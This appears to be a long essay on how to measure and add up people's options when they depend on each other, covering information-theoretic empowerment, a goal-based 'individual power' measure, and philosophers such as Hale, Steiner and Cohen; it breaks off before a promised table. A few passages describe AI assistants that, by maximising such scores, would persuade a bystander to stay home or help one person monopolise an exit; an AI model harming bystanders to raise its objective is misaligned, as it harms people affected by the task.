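# Adding up people's empowerment when their options conflict or depend on each other

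## How one person's options are measured, and how other people change them

Empowerment, in the technical sense, measures how much a person's actions can determine what happens later. Computer scientists proposed it in 2005 as a motive for robots and simulated animals that have no particular task, since they can still prefer places where they have more options. Several groups have since applied the measure to people. An AI assistant, for example, could try to widen its user's options without finding out what the user wants to do with them. Amartya Sen's capability approach in economics is closely related. It judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, rather than by their income or satisfaction.

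Measuring a person's options is attractive because options can have value before anyone knows their use. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) open *Empowerment*, their survey of the early work, by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to own one. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open.

Some of a person's options depend on what other people do. You can marry only if somebody agrees to marry you, you can be first in a queue only if nobody else is, and you can drive through a green light at speed only because other drivers stop at red. To add up such options across a population, you first have to count them for one person, and that count depends heavily on what you assume about everybody else.

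A small example shows how heavily one person's options can depend on what someone else does. Ana and Ben live on the same side of a river. The bridge has one lane and two slots a day, morning and evening. Each of them picks a slot or stays at home, and if both pick the same slot, neither crosses. Ana's day can end in three ways: she crossed in the morning, she crossed in the evening, or she did not cross. We can't say how many of these options she has without specifying what Ben does.

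### Empowerment as channel capacity

*Empowerment*, the 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, introduced the measure with a definition borrowed from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The definition treats a person's action as a message sent, what she later observes as the message received, and the world as the channel between them. If her actions make no difference to what she observes, the channel carries no information.

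To put a number on this, start with the entropy H(S), which is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the outcome S before it happens. Some of that uncertainty remains even when one knows which action A she took. Call the remainder H(S | A). The difference between the two is the mutual information between action and outcome, and it depends on how often she takes each action. Since the point is to measure what she could do and not what she does, Klyubin and colleagues take the largest value that any mix of actions can produce:

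E = max over p(a) of [ H(S) − H(S | A) ]

This maximum is the capacity of the channel. When each action has only one possible result, H(S | A) is zero and the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of outcomes she can reach and tell apart. So if Ben stays at home, Ana has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Salge and colleagues reproduce a standard example in which an agent moves through a 10 × 10 maze. In five moves, it can reach 11 different cells from the worst position and about 46 from the best, so it has between 3.46 and 5.52 bits.

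Chance makes the calculation harder, and it generally requires an iterative algorithm, but the bridge example is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose Ben crosses every day and picks his slot by coin flip. Ana now gets across half the time, whether she tries the morning or the evening, while staying at home still has a certain result. Her best mix of actions is one third each, which gives H(S) = 1.25 bits. Two of her three actions leave one bit of uncertainty about the outcome because it depends on Ben's coin, so H(S | A) is 0.67 bits. Subtracting this from H(S) gives an empowerment of 0.58 bits, or log₂ 1.5. Ana has the same car and bridge as before, but Ben's random choice of slot has reduced her empowerment by one bit.

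The model of Klyubin and colleagues includes Ben in a variable R, "the rest of the system", along with the weather and the state of the road, so the formula has no separate term for him. The channel already reflects whatever he does. Ana's empowerment still depends on whether she knows what he is about to do. If Ben sends her a message each dawn with his choice of slot, she can always take the other one or stay at home. That gives her two sure outcomes, or 1 bit of empowerment. Salge and colleagues give the general result that knowing the state of the world never lowers average empowerment. Here, knowing Ben's choice adds 0.42 bits, although Ana has the same actions as before.

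### Individual power as a count of goals

Channel capacity counts any influence that a creature can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a creature living in the dark would therefore keep the ability to produce a flash that its own eyes can see, whether or not the flash was useful.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead. A goal, for them, is just a set of states of the world that somebody might conceivably want. For each possible goal g they ask how likely the person would be to reach it if they tried, given how everyone else behaves, with a discount for delay. This is the goal-attainment capability C(g). Individual power is then

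I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, with ζ = 2,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Someone who can attain any of k goals for sure has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment.

Neither measure requires knowledge of what people want, because channel capacity doesn't involve goals and individual power counts every goal equally. An AI system that computes individual power needs a model of what Ana would do if she wanted to cross in the evening, but it doesn't need to estimate whether she wants to.

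Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions that they think any such measure should meet. Renaming the goals or adding an unreachable one should not change the score. A better chance at any goal should raise it. A goal whose chances are the same in two situations should not affect which of the two scores higher. These conditions require a sum with one term per goal. If the measure must also include a preference for reliability, and discounting all goals equally must never reverse a comparison, each term has to be a power of C with an exponent above 1. For power over two unrelated matters to add up, the formula has to take the logarithm of the sum.

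*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, uses coin tosses to explain the preference for reliability. In one case, a person chooses between two sure outcomes. In the other, they choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of possible results, so they can reach any of four goals with 50% probability. With ζ = 2, the sum for the tosses is 4 × (½)² = 1, which makes them worth 0 bits, while the sure outcomes are worth 1 bit. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases because the person still controls which coin is tossed.

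The choice of exactly 2 has a weaker basis. Someone who can bring about any of k outcomes at will scores log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham suggest that someone for whom pure chance picks one of the k should score equally far below zero, and only ζ = 2 does that. It is an argument from symmetry, and a reader who cares little for symmetry could defend 1.5 or 3. (Their full definition avoids negative scores by requiring that the present state already fulfil some goal. They drop this requirement when they compare the measure with empowerment, and the figures for the bridge drop it too, along with the discount.)

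The table below compares the two measures, treating Ana's three outcomes as her possible goals. The middle columns show her chance of each outcome if she tries for it.

| What Ben does | Crossed, morning | Crossed, evening | Not crossed | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Morning, evening or home, equally likely | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
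| Always crosses, slot by coin flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Follows Ana into whichever slot she picks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always crosses in the evening, by a norm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row is closest to what Heitzig and Potham would do without further information about Ben, since they average other people's behaviour over all the goals those people might have. The fourth row gives what Ana can guarantee whatever Ben does. She can be sure only of staying on her own side of the river, and one guaranteed outcome is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

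Individual power and empowerment also differ when people make mistakes. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person chooses from a menu, giving the item she wants a weight of e^β and every other item a weight of 1. With ζ = 2, her individual power peaks at about e^β − 1 items, which is 19 when β = 3, and falls if the menu gets longer than that. Her empowerment keeps growing with the menu, because it is a maximum over everything she could do and doesn't account for her mistakes.

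### How the two measures are related

Heitzig and Potham prove lower bounds on individual power for the simplest case, in which one perfectly rational person makes one decision and the goals are the single outcomes. With ζ = 1, individual power is never smaller than empowerment. With ζ = 2, they prove a weaker bound, that individual power is never smaller than the maximum of H(S) − 2H(S | A). This is a penalised version of empowerment that subtracts the randomness remaining after the person acts twice instead of once. In the example of Ana and the coin-flipping Ben, Ana has 0.58 bits of empowerment and would have 1 bit of individual power at ζ = 1. At ζ = 2 the bound guarantees her only 0.17 bits, so the match at 0.58 in the table is a coincidence. The choice between two coin tosses shows that individual power can also fall below empowerment at ζ = 2.

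A paper of 4 November 2026 fills in more of the space between them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, define goal revelation as the information that an observer gains about a person's goal by watching what happens. They then prove a chain for one human:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

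The floor rises with individual power. It holds because an observer can guess the person's goal by looking at which one came true. If she attains most goals she tries for, the guess is usually right, and a standard result, Fano's inequality, converts that success rate into a minimum amount of information. Directed information is the information that flows from her actions into events, step by step, as she reacts to what she sees. Revelation cannot exceed it, because a goal can affect the world only through actions. Directed information cannot exceed empowerment, because empowerment is its maximum over a set of behaviours that includes her real one. For Ana and the coin-flipping Ben, if the observer thinks her three goals equally likely, the floor is 0.08, and revelation, directed information and empowerment are all 0.58.

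None of these inequalities holds in reverse. In one counterexample, a person has four possible goals and three time steps. Under one robot policy, she can flip seven switches that don't affect any goal, but she can't reach any of the goals. Under another, she can reach whichever goal she likes. Her empowerment is 9 bits with the switches and 3.70 bits with the goals, so an assistant that maximises empowerment would give her the switches. In another example, the wires of a two-goal interface are crossed, so each goal produces the other's result. The observer learns 0.9 bits whether or not the wires are crossed, but crossing them cuts the person's success rate from 90% to zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that a guarantee about what people can attain has to be based on attainment itself.

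They also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The chain held in all 50,000 states, as it must, but the state with the most empowerment was also the state with the most revelation in only 57.8% of environments. This set-up excludes useless switches and crossed wires by design, so I expect less agreement elsewhere.

The theorem covers one human and one robot. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it the base case for an extension to several people with private goals who share one course of events, and they found no existing work on that extension. In the bridge example, an observer who sees that Ana failed to cross cannot tell whether she stayed at home or ran into Ben. Ben's pursuit of his goal therefore makes hers harder to infer, which suggests why the extension is hard.

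### Three ways of depending on Ben

Suppose Ana wants both of them across the river by nightfall, perhaps to carry something heavy on the other side. This is a joint option because she has it only if Ben cooperates by taking the slot she leaves free. Her chance of it is one half if Ben flips a coin and zero if he stays at home. So assuming Ben is absent, which gave Ana her highest score, removes every option that she has only with him.

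Crossing in the morning is a positional option, because only one of them can do it on any given day. Positional options make simple addition misleading. If Ana and Ben are each scored as though the other were at home, each has 1.58 bits and the total is 3.17 bits, or nine combinations of outcomes. Two of the nine are impossible, because they cannot both cross in the morning or both cross in the evening. The remaining seven amount to 2.81 bits. This literature has included positional goods from the start. Klyubin and colleagues motivate empowerment partly with the example of a chimpanzee's social status, which brings more choice of mates. Salge and colleagues report that when several agents each maximise their own empowerment, some situations resemble zero-sum games, in which one agent can gain only if another loses, while in others every agent ends up with a lot of empowerment.

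Some options exist because people follow a norm. Suppose the village agrees that Ana crosses the bridge in the morning and Ben in the evening. Ana loses her evening crossing, which used to work half the time, but her morning crossing becomes reliable, and her score rises from 0.58 bits to 1 bit. Ben loses his morning crossing and gains the same amount. The norm doesn't stop Ben from turning up in the morning, however, so Ana's guaranteed count stays at 0 bits unless something actually keeps him off the bridge then.

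The capability approach has had trouble with the same dependence. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, set out Sen's formal definition, in which a person's capability is the set of things she could do or be, given the goods she can get and the ways she can use them. The definition has no explicit term for other people's choices, and they note that special problems arise once several people choose. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, makes the problem explicit with a car sale. Sona paid $500 for a car that is worth $900 to Ravi, and she offers it to him for $600. Both gain from the sale. But if Ravi has a gun, his best move is to threaten Sona, and hers is to hand over the car, which loses her $500. A law that makes the threat unprofitable restores the sale. The law takes an option from Ravi and protects Sona, much as the norm at the bridge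 does.

Parikh's model includes how much each person values each outcome, which exposes a weakness in only counting options. Before she was threatened with a gun, Sona could sell the car or keep it, and now she can hand it over or defy an armed man. Each choice has two possible outcomes, so each counts as 1 bit when looking one step ahead. A measure that ignores preferences can detect the robbery only by looking further ahead, to what Sona can still do without a car or with a bullet wound.

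### What to assume, and how to add

Ana's options at the bridge range from 0 to 1.58 bits, depending on Ben, so any measure of one person's options must assume something about how everyone else will behave. Counting only the options she is guaranteed protects against bad surprises, but it leaves out joint options and most of what norms provide, which is a large part of ordinary life. Counting the options she has if others behave as expected keeps these, but it requires a model of how people behave, norms included, and that model may be wrong. With this method, an assistant working for Ana might also persuade Ben to stay at home, because that is the quickest way to raise her score.

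A second question is how to combine everyone's counts. Under the norm of fixed slots, the total is 2 bits. Under a rule that gives Ana priority, she announces her slot each day and Ben may have the other. Ana can then reach all three of her outcomes for sure, which gives her 1.58 bits. If she crosses every day and favours neither slot, Ben's individual power before the announcement is 0.58 bits, and the total is 2.17 bits. Simple addition therefore favours giving Ana priority, while a rule that puts whoever has least first favours the fixed slots. Heitzig and Potham's rule for combining people's power gives extra weight to those with little. Addition can also leave the stronger party worse off. In the simulations of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant that maximised the sum of its user's and a bystander's empowerment protected the bystander in about half of the layouts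 where there had been harm, but reduced the user's empowerment.

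## Philosophical arguments about freedom that depends on what others do

If every option that Ana gains is one that Ben loses, no policy can change the total, so there is no point in adding their options up. Some political philosophers have held roughly this view of freedom. Others reply that freedom can grow for everyone at once. Much of the dispute depends on what it means to be free to do something when other people could interfere, and anyone who measures people's options has to answer the same question.

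### Property as a constraint on everyone else

The American law professor Robert Hale wrote the classic statement of the idea that one person's right is another person's constraint. His *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) reviews a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to stop people from using force and otherwise mostly leave the economy alone. Carver treated the protection of property as part of keeping the peace. Hale pointed out that the law forbids you to handle another person's goods even peacefully, so when the state protects a property right, it forces everyone except the owner to keep off.

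The owner can lift this prohibition, and usually charges for doing so. Five cents buys legal permission to eat a particular bag of peanuts. Hale applied the same reasoning to a worker with no money. No law forbids him to eat, but the law forbids him to eat any food that actually exists without its owner's consent. Land and machinery have owners too, so he can't easily grow food or make something to sell. Unless he finds a way around this, he must work on some employer's terms or starve, and Hale concluded that the law of property is what coerces him.

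Hale also thought that coercion is mutual. Workers can withhold their labour and customers can withhold their money, and what each person earns depends on how much damage they could do by refusing to cooperate. He did not mean this as a condemnation. Suppose a driver offers to steer around you for a thousand dollars. Most people would call that a threat, while an offer to work for a thousand dollars sounds like a promise. Hale argued that we see the two differently because we already believe the driver has a duty to steer around you. If "coercion" just means pressure that somebody has no right to apply, then condemning the pressure for being coercive is circular.

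According to *Are Markets Coercive?*, progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives now both use Hale's argument to indict capitalism. His own text only partly supports them. He wrote that shifting control of a factory from its owner to public officials or a union would neither increase nor reduce the constraint, but only transfer it to different people. He said much the same about communism as a whole.

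Hale distinguished constraint from the physical power to act, and a restriction can increase people's total power to act. Traffic police constrain every driver, yet the average person can get around more easily because of them. He wrote that whether other restrictions have this effect depends on the facts of each case. The norm of fixed slots at the bridge does have this effect, since it forbids Ana and Ben one crossing each but raises their total empowerment from 1.17 bits to 2 bits.

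### Whether freedom can only be redistributed

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner made a stronger claim than Hale's. In *How Free* (1983), he asked on what grounds anyone could say that a poor farmer in the Appalachians has more liberty than an inmate of a comfortable modern prison. Comparing them requires a rule for counting liberties. His *An Essay on Rights* (1994) starts from the strict definition that a person is unfree to do something if and only if somebody else's action makes it impossible. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996) quotes and criticises this definition.

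*Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006) summarises Steiner's argument, which starts from the premise that any particular action happens at some place and time and uses particular things. If you are free to perform the action, you either possess those things already or would possess them if you acted. Two people can't both possess the same thing in this way at the same time, so each thing makes one person free and everybody else unfree. Steiner concluded that the total amount of individual liberty can't rise or fall, and that politics can only redistribute it. He called this the Law of Conservation of Liberty. He saw a hint of the idea in Marx, who remarked in 1842 that freedom of the press does exist in a country with censorship, but only the government has it.

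New technology looks like an obvious counterexample. Nobody in classical Athens could get a cold beer from the refrigerator. Steiner answers that the invention brought new unfreedoms along with the new freedom, because he can open his own refrigerator but his neighbour won't let him open the one next door.

Total freedom can stay fixed even when everyone gains options, if each person's freedom is measured as a share of the things that exist. If ten villagers have one refrigerator each, and each can open only their own, then each has a tenth of the total refrigerator freedom and the shares add up to 1. If everyone gets a second refrigerator, each villager can open twice as many as before, but two out of twenty is still a tenth, so the shares still add up to 1. A measure that counted what each person can do, without comparing it to what they are barred from, would go up.

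Steiner's law matters for any theory on which governments should maximise freedom. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* objects that such theories would permit violating a few people's liberty whenever many others gained enough. If total freedom can't change, as Steiner's law holds, no violation can be justified this way, and the only question left is how freedom should be distributed. The law also implies that abolishing slavery added nothing to the freedom of society as a whole and only moved freedom from the owners to the people they had owned. Steiner can still say that the earlier distribution was monstrous, but many readers will think that the total rose as well.

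Steiner's definition has a weakness, because it allows two people to each be free to do something that only one of them can do. He wrote that Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990 but could not both have been free to win. The review on Bleeding Heart Libertarians raises the case of two opponents who could each concede the match. They can't both concede, but if neither intends to, neither makes it impossible for the other, so by Steiner's definition each is free to concede. Similarly, any standing passenger can take an empty seat on a bus, as long as nobody else is about to.

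In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Ian Carter argued that the error comes from confusing the number of actions a possible world can contain with the number of freedoms it can contain. Only one person can sit in a given seat at a given moment. But if ten passengers are standing and none of them is going to move, each of them would get the seat if they tried, so there are ten freedoms. Carter concluded that a group's freedom can vary and that it depends partly on the structure of property rights.

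Matthew Kramer's *The Quality of Freedom* (2003) defines freedom differently, in a way that makes it even easier for freedom to grow. For Kramer, you are free to do whatever you are able to do, but you are unfree to do something only if other people are responsible for your inability. Otherwise you are merely unable, which is neither free nor unfree. A cure for blindness makes people free to read road signs they were merely unable to read before, and nobody has to become unfree as a result. The University of Cambridge's page on the book, *Professor Matthew Kramer*, describes its main aim as showing that each person's overall freedom and each society's aggregate freedom can be measured, and there would be little reason to measure the aggregate if it never changed.

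Steiner is right, at least about shares, if being free means having exclusive control over things, while Carter and Kramer are right if it means that you would succeed if you tried, given how others will behave. Goal-attainment capability is a version of the second definition that replaces "would succeed" with a probability, so total power in bits can rise or fall, even in constant-sum games. The known conservation result for such games concerns a different measure, the average reward that each player could attain, and it holds only when everyone is already playing a best response to the others.

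The bridge example is awkward for Steiner's law of conservation of liberty, even on his own terms. When Ana and Ben both drive onto the bridge in the morning, each makes it impossible for the other to cross, so neither is free to cross in that slot. Steiner could answer that each still controls the stretch of road under their own car. This preserves the law, but only by giving the same weight to blocking a bridge as to crossing it.

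### Cohen's locked room

Each of the ten bus passengers is free to take the seat only because the others stay where they are. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen built his best-known example around this kind of condition in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). As Schmidt (2020) describes it in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, ten people are in a room whose only exit is a huge locked door. A single heavy key lies at various distances from them. Whoever takes it to the door can open the door just wide enough to get out alone. The door then closes, and nobody left inside can open it again. In the example, no one actually leaves. Cohen concluded that each person is free to leave, but that they are collectively unfree.

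Ehring's *Are Workers Forced to Work?* explains that Cohen found an ambiguity in the Marxist claim that capitalism forces workers to sell their labour, which can be false of each worker individually but true of workers as a group. The philosopher George Brenkert disputed that the claim can be false of individual workers. In *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, Cohen (1985) replied by repeating his reason, which is that there are more routes out of the working class than there are workers trying to use them. Each worker's freedom therefore depends on how few of the others are trying to leave.

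Adding up each person's options greatly overstates what the group can do. Consider only whether each person ends up inside or outside. While the other nine stay put, each person can secure either result, which is 1 bit, so the sum for ten people is 10 bits. That corresponds to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of who is in and who is out. Only 11 of these are possible, because either everyone stays or exactly one person leaves. Eleven outcomes amount to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits, so the sum is 6.54 bits too high. With a hundred people, the sum would be 100 bits and the true figure 6.66.

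Schmidt compares this room with one where everybody can leave in turn. All 1,024 combinations are possible in the second room, so the group has 10 bits of empowerment whichever way one counts. Adding up each person's empowerment gives 10 bits for both rooms, although the second is plainly freer.

The sum for the locked room assumes that nobody else tries to leave. The table below varies this assumption, using the formula for individual power from the previous section. If several people go for the key at once, one of them gets it at random.

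| What the other nine do | Chance of getting out by trying | Individual power (bits) | Sum for ten people (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None tries | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Each tries with probability 1/10 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 5.10 |
| Each tries with probability 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| All try | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Somebody always gets there first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the room where everyone can leave, the sum is 10 bits in every row. A measure based on expected behaviour therefore distinguishes the two rooms, except when everyone is expected to stay put, the case Cohen described.

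The third row has an unpleasant consequence. Suppose one inmate seizes the key and keeps it. He now has 1 bit, because he can leave or stay as he likes, and the other nine have none. Their chance of getting out has dropped from 20% to zero, but the total has risen from 0.56 bits to 1 bit. Someone who wanted to maximise the sum of individual power would help him do it. (Empowerment gives a different answer here. The scramble is worth about 1.13 bits in total, slightly more than the monopoly, because empowerment penalises unreliable options less.)

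Counting the outcomes open to the group would not protect the other nine either. If the man with the key decided who, if anyone, could leave, the group could still end up in any of 11 ways, so its score would still be 3.46 bits. The score correctly counts the group's possible outcomes but does not reflect who chooses among them.

### Whether groups can be unfree

Cohen concluded that collective unfreedom is something over and above the freedom of individuals. Most of his critics want to describe freedom only in terms of individuals, and Schmidt gives several reasons to do this. Freedom is valuable because it is valuable to individual people, for example by letting them pursue their own plans and change them later. Liberals also have a historical reason to be wary, since Isaiah Berlin warned that talk of a group's "real" freedom can be an excuse for restricting its members.

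Schmidt's most practical objection is that there are too many groups. A single person belongs to a class, a religion, the fans of hip hop and the set of everyone with the same surname. If groups have freedom of their own, someone has to decide which groups to include in the total, and it is hard to see on what basis. Counting only individuals avoids this problem without ignoring cooperation. Tim can skate in a formation only if others join him, and this joint option is counted as one of Tim's own. Frank Hindriks, whom Schmidt cites, argues that only a group that can make decisions, such as a company, could be free or unfree, which rules out ten people who happen to share a room.

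These seem good reasons not to add a separate term for the group. But the 6.54 bits remain, so the correction has to come from the individual scores.

The most direct correction is to count an option only if everyone can use it at the same time. Nobody in the locked room would then be free to leave, and the sum would be zero. But this rule would also score telephones, roads and hospitals at close to nothing. The philosopher John Gray had already shown the problem in his reply to Cohen. A telephone network can't carry everyone's calls at once, but nobody thinks this makes its subscribers unfree. Basing the count on ordinary use handles Gray's case much better, because each subscriber gets nearly the whole bit if calls nearly always go through.

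Kramer answers this by looking at combinations of options. He follows Carter, who noted that a gunman who demands your money or your life leaves you able to keep either but not both. Someone who moves from the open room to the locked one likewise loses the option of leaving without trapping the others, but gains the option of leaving and trapping them. Counting options therefore does not settle which room is freer, so Kramer gives more weight to the better option. This solution does not work for individual power or empowerment, because both are designed to be measured without judging which options are worth having.

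Weighting options by quality also creates problems. Steiner considered a woman, Blue, who is free to do two things worth +10 and +8 and unfree to do a third worth −9. If we add the values, removing the restraint on the third reduces her freedom from 18 to 9, which makes no sense. Steiner responded by excluding actions of negative value. The review on Bleeding Heart Libertarians has a better solution, distinguishing the value of an action from the value of being able to do it. For example, being able to jump out of a third-floor window does Blue no harm, even though jumping would.

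Schmidt argues that Kramer's answer is incomplete even with good weights. In his variation on the room, nine of the ten prisoners are guilty and would serve exactly the sentences they deserve if an escape left them behind. The tenth is innocent but would be locked up for life, and she has to wait two hours before she may leave. Her leaving would wrong nobody, so Kramer has no reason to discount that option. But during those two hours, any of the others could take away nearly all her freedom by escaping first.

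Schmidt's own solution comes from Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which a person is dominated to the extent that she does not control someone else's power to interfere in her choices. A friend who can visit me unannounced does not dominate me, because I can shut the door, ask her to go, or call the police if she came in while I was away. The people in the locked room have no such remedies. Once somebody has left, the rest can neither undo it nor punish him, and a person can prevent it only by leaving first and trapping everyone else. Telephone subscribers are in a better position, because no single caller can block my line and thousands are unlikely to coordinate to do so.

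This explains why the first row of the table looks wrong. Although nobody is going to leave, it is still bad to be in a position where anybody could. Schmidt makes the same point with a slave whose reliably kind master lets him do as he pleases. A measure based on expected behaviour would score the slave as highly as a free man with the same choices. A measure that counted only guarantees would correctly score him at zero, but it would also give the telephone no value, since all the other subscribers might call at once.

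No simple rule fits both the slave and the telephone. To separate them, one has to ask whether one person's change of mind could make things go wrong, or whether it would take thousands of people acting together. Heitzig and Potham's practice of averaging over the goals that other people might have partly captures this difference. Some of the master's possible goals would lead him to interfere, so the slave's score falls even if the master is kind today. How far it falls depends on the weight given to those goals, which Pettit's theory does not specify.

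### Goods that not everyone can have

The key in Cohen's room is scarce, but someone could relieve the scarcity by cutting more keys and fixing the door. Other options would stay scarce no matter what anyone built. The economist Fred Hirsch drew wide attention to such options in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he argued that economic growth cannot satisfy everyone's demand for what he called positional goods. He included both things that depend on rank and things that crowding spoils, such as a quiet beach. It is better to separate the two when adding up options.

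A second lane on the bridge would remove one kind of conflict between Ana and Ben but not another. Each could then cross in the morning, cross in the evening or stay at home, whatever the other did. All nine combinations would be possible, and the naive sum of 3.17 bits would be correct. A morning crossing was therefore positional only because the bridge was narrow. But no number of lanes would let both of them be the first to cross, because being first is defined by the other person's position.

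*Positional Goods and Social Equality* calls goods of the second sort position-defined, and its main example is status, in particular a person's standing as a citizen. It is impossible to increase these goods or to remove their positional aspects. Many real options mix the two sorts. A government can create more university places, but it can't give everyone a place at a university that is better than most.

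The economist Ugo Pagano argued that power is a positional good. One person can exercise power only if someone else is subject to it, so Pagano treated the subordinate as consuming a negative amount of the same good. His claim is plausible for power *over* people. If a manager decides which of eight jobs a worker does each day, the manager has 3 bits of empowerment that the worker would otherwise have had. But empowerment differs from power in Pagano's sense. The worker's empowerment with respect to those jobs falls to zero but can't become negative, and much of what people can do, such as reading or crossing a wide bridge, requires no subordinate. A measure in bits includes both power over people and the power to do things that require no subordinate, so the total can rise while some people gain command over others.

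Positional goods also affect the argument about equality. Critics of equality often object that it can be achieved by levelling down, which means taking from those who have more without giving anything to those who have less. Many philosophers have therefore rejected equality as a goal in itself, and would rather ensure that everyone has enough or give extra weight to the worst off. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift showed in a 2006 paper that this objection is weaker for positional goods (a draft abstract appeared in Crooked Timber's *More on Positional Goods* in 2004). Levelling down a positional good can make people who had less of it better off in absolute terms, because it improves their chances of getting something else. Freiman points out in *Priority and Position* (2014) that someone who cares only about helping the worse off, and not about equality, therefore still has a reason to level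 down.

Suppose Ana and Ben apply for one job, which goes to whoever has more schooling, with a coin flip if they are equal. Ana has sixteen years and Ben has twelve. The table shows their individual power over two outcomes, having the job and not having it.

| Situation | Ana (bits) | Ben (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has more schooling | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both have twelve years | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
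| The employer draws lots and ignores schooling | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| There are two jobs | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Cutting Ana's schooling helps Ben but lowers the total, so it counts as a loss under addition and as an improvement under a rule that gives enough extra weight to the person with less. The table omits schooling's other benefits. If Ana is training as a doctor, Ben may one day be her patient, and he would be worse off if she had learned less. Brighouse and Swift acknowledge that many goods have both positional and non-positional value, and that an inequality that hurts someone in one competition may leave them better off overall.

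The last two rows illustrate the main reply in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*. Drawing lots gives Ben the same chance as levelling down would, and Ana keeps what she has learned. A second job is better for both of them. Someone who cares about the worse off should often prefer such measures, so the case for levelling down is strongest where they are unavailable, as they always are for a good like status.

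### How far argument can go

Cohen's imaginary room proves that adding up individual scores can give 1,024 possible outcomes when there are only 11, but it doesn't show how large the error is in practice. If the door let out up to five people instead of one, 638 combinations would be possible. The group would then have 9.32 bits, and the sum of individual scores, 10 bits, would be only 0.68 bits too high.

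Whether working-class life is more like a room whose door lets out one person or one whose door lets out five depends on how many routes out there are and how many people try to take them. Cohen's defence of individual freedom relied on an estimate of those numbers. Gray's example depends on how many people telephone at once. The case for levelling down depends on how much of what people want from education is rank, and surveys of people's concern for rank have some bearing on this. Philosophers can explain which of these quantities matter and why, but the quantities still have to be measured.

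## Theorems on guarantees, rights and exchange

Some questions about conflicting options can be answered exactly without measurement. A two-line proof shows that if each person's score counts only what she can guarantee whatever everyone else does, one person's options never conflict with another's. But such a score leaves out every option that needs someone else's cooperation. Economists who study rights and markets have looked for ways to include those options without counting impossible combinations.

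### What people and groups can guarantee

In *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982), Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg described a voting committee by its effectivity function, which lists which groups of members can force the result into which sets of outcomes. Peleg's *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (1998) used these functions to describe the distribution of power in a whole society.

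One of his examples comes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Two people, say Ana and Ben, each own a white shirt and a blue shirt, and each must wear one of them, so there are four possible outcomes. By wearing white, Ana can force the outcome to be one of the two in which her shirt is white. She can't force any single outcome, because Ben chooses his own shirt. Together they can force any of the four.

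A group S can force a set of outcomes X if its members have some combination of actions that leads to an outcome in X whatever everyone outside S does. Suppose that S can force X, that T can force Y, and that S and T have no members in common. If each group takes the actions that force its set, the outcome is in both X and Y, whatever everyone else does.

Game theorists call this property superadditivity. It implies that a sum of guarantees can be too low but never too high. Suppose Ana can guarantee any one of k results, no two of which can happen together, and Ben can guarantee any one of m such results. All k × m combinations must then be possible, so the sum of their guaranteed bits cannot exceed the number of bits open to them as a pair. In Cohen's locked room, by contrast, scores based on expected behaviour added up to 6.54 bits too many.

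Peleg also proves a converse. For any list of powers that meets three conditions, some game form gives each group exactly those powers. The conditions are that separate groups' powers combine in this way, a group that can force a set can also force any larger set, and everyone together can bring about any outcome. In the game form he constructs, everybody names a group they belong to and a set of outcomes that the list lets this group force. The demand takes effect if all the group's members name the same group and set. Superadditivity ensures that the successful demands leave at least one outcome. If they leave several, one person chooses among them. To determine who, everybody also names a whole number, and the sum is divided by the number of people. The remainder picks the person. Whatever numbers a group's members name, an outsider could name one that gives her the choice, so no group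 can count on more power than the list allows.

A person's guarantees include powers to block others. Ana can't guarantee that she gets across the one-lane bridge, but by driving onto it every morning, she can guarantee that Ben doesn't cross at that time. This power adds nothing to her score in bits, because whatever she does, Ben has an action that leaves each of them on their own side.

### The safe with two keys

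Suppose a safe opens only if Ana and Ben both turn their keys. Each can guarantee that it stays shut, but neither can guarantee that it opens, so each has one guaranteed result, or 0 bits. Together they can guarantee either result, so as a pair they have 1 bit. Even if both badly want what is inside, being able to open the safe together adds nothing to their individual scores, which would be the same if the door were welded shut.

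Assuming that the other person will cooperate causes the opposite error, an overcount. If Ana can rely on Ben to turn his key, she decides whether the safe opens, which gives her 1 bit of empowerment. Ben likewise has 1 bit if he can rely on Ana. The sum is 2 bits, but the safe can only be open or shut, so there is only 1 bit to control.

Marriage works in the same way. In another of Gibbard's examples that Peleg analyses, Angelina could stay single, marry Edwin or marry a judge. On her own, she can guarantee only that she stays single, and each man can guarantee only that she doesn't marry him. Only a couple acting together can bring about a marriage. The table compares the sum of individual guarantees with what everyone could do together.

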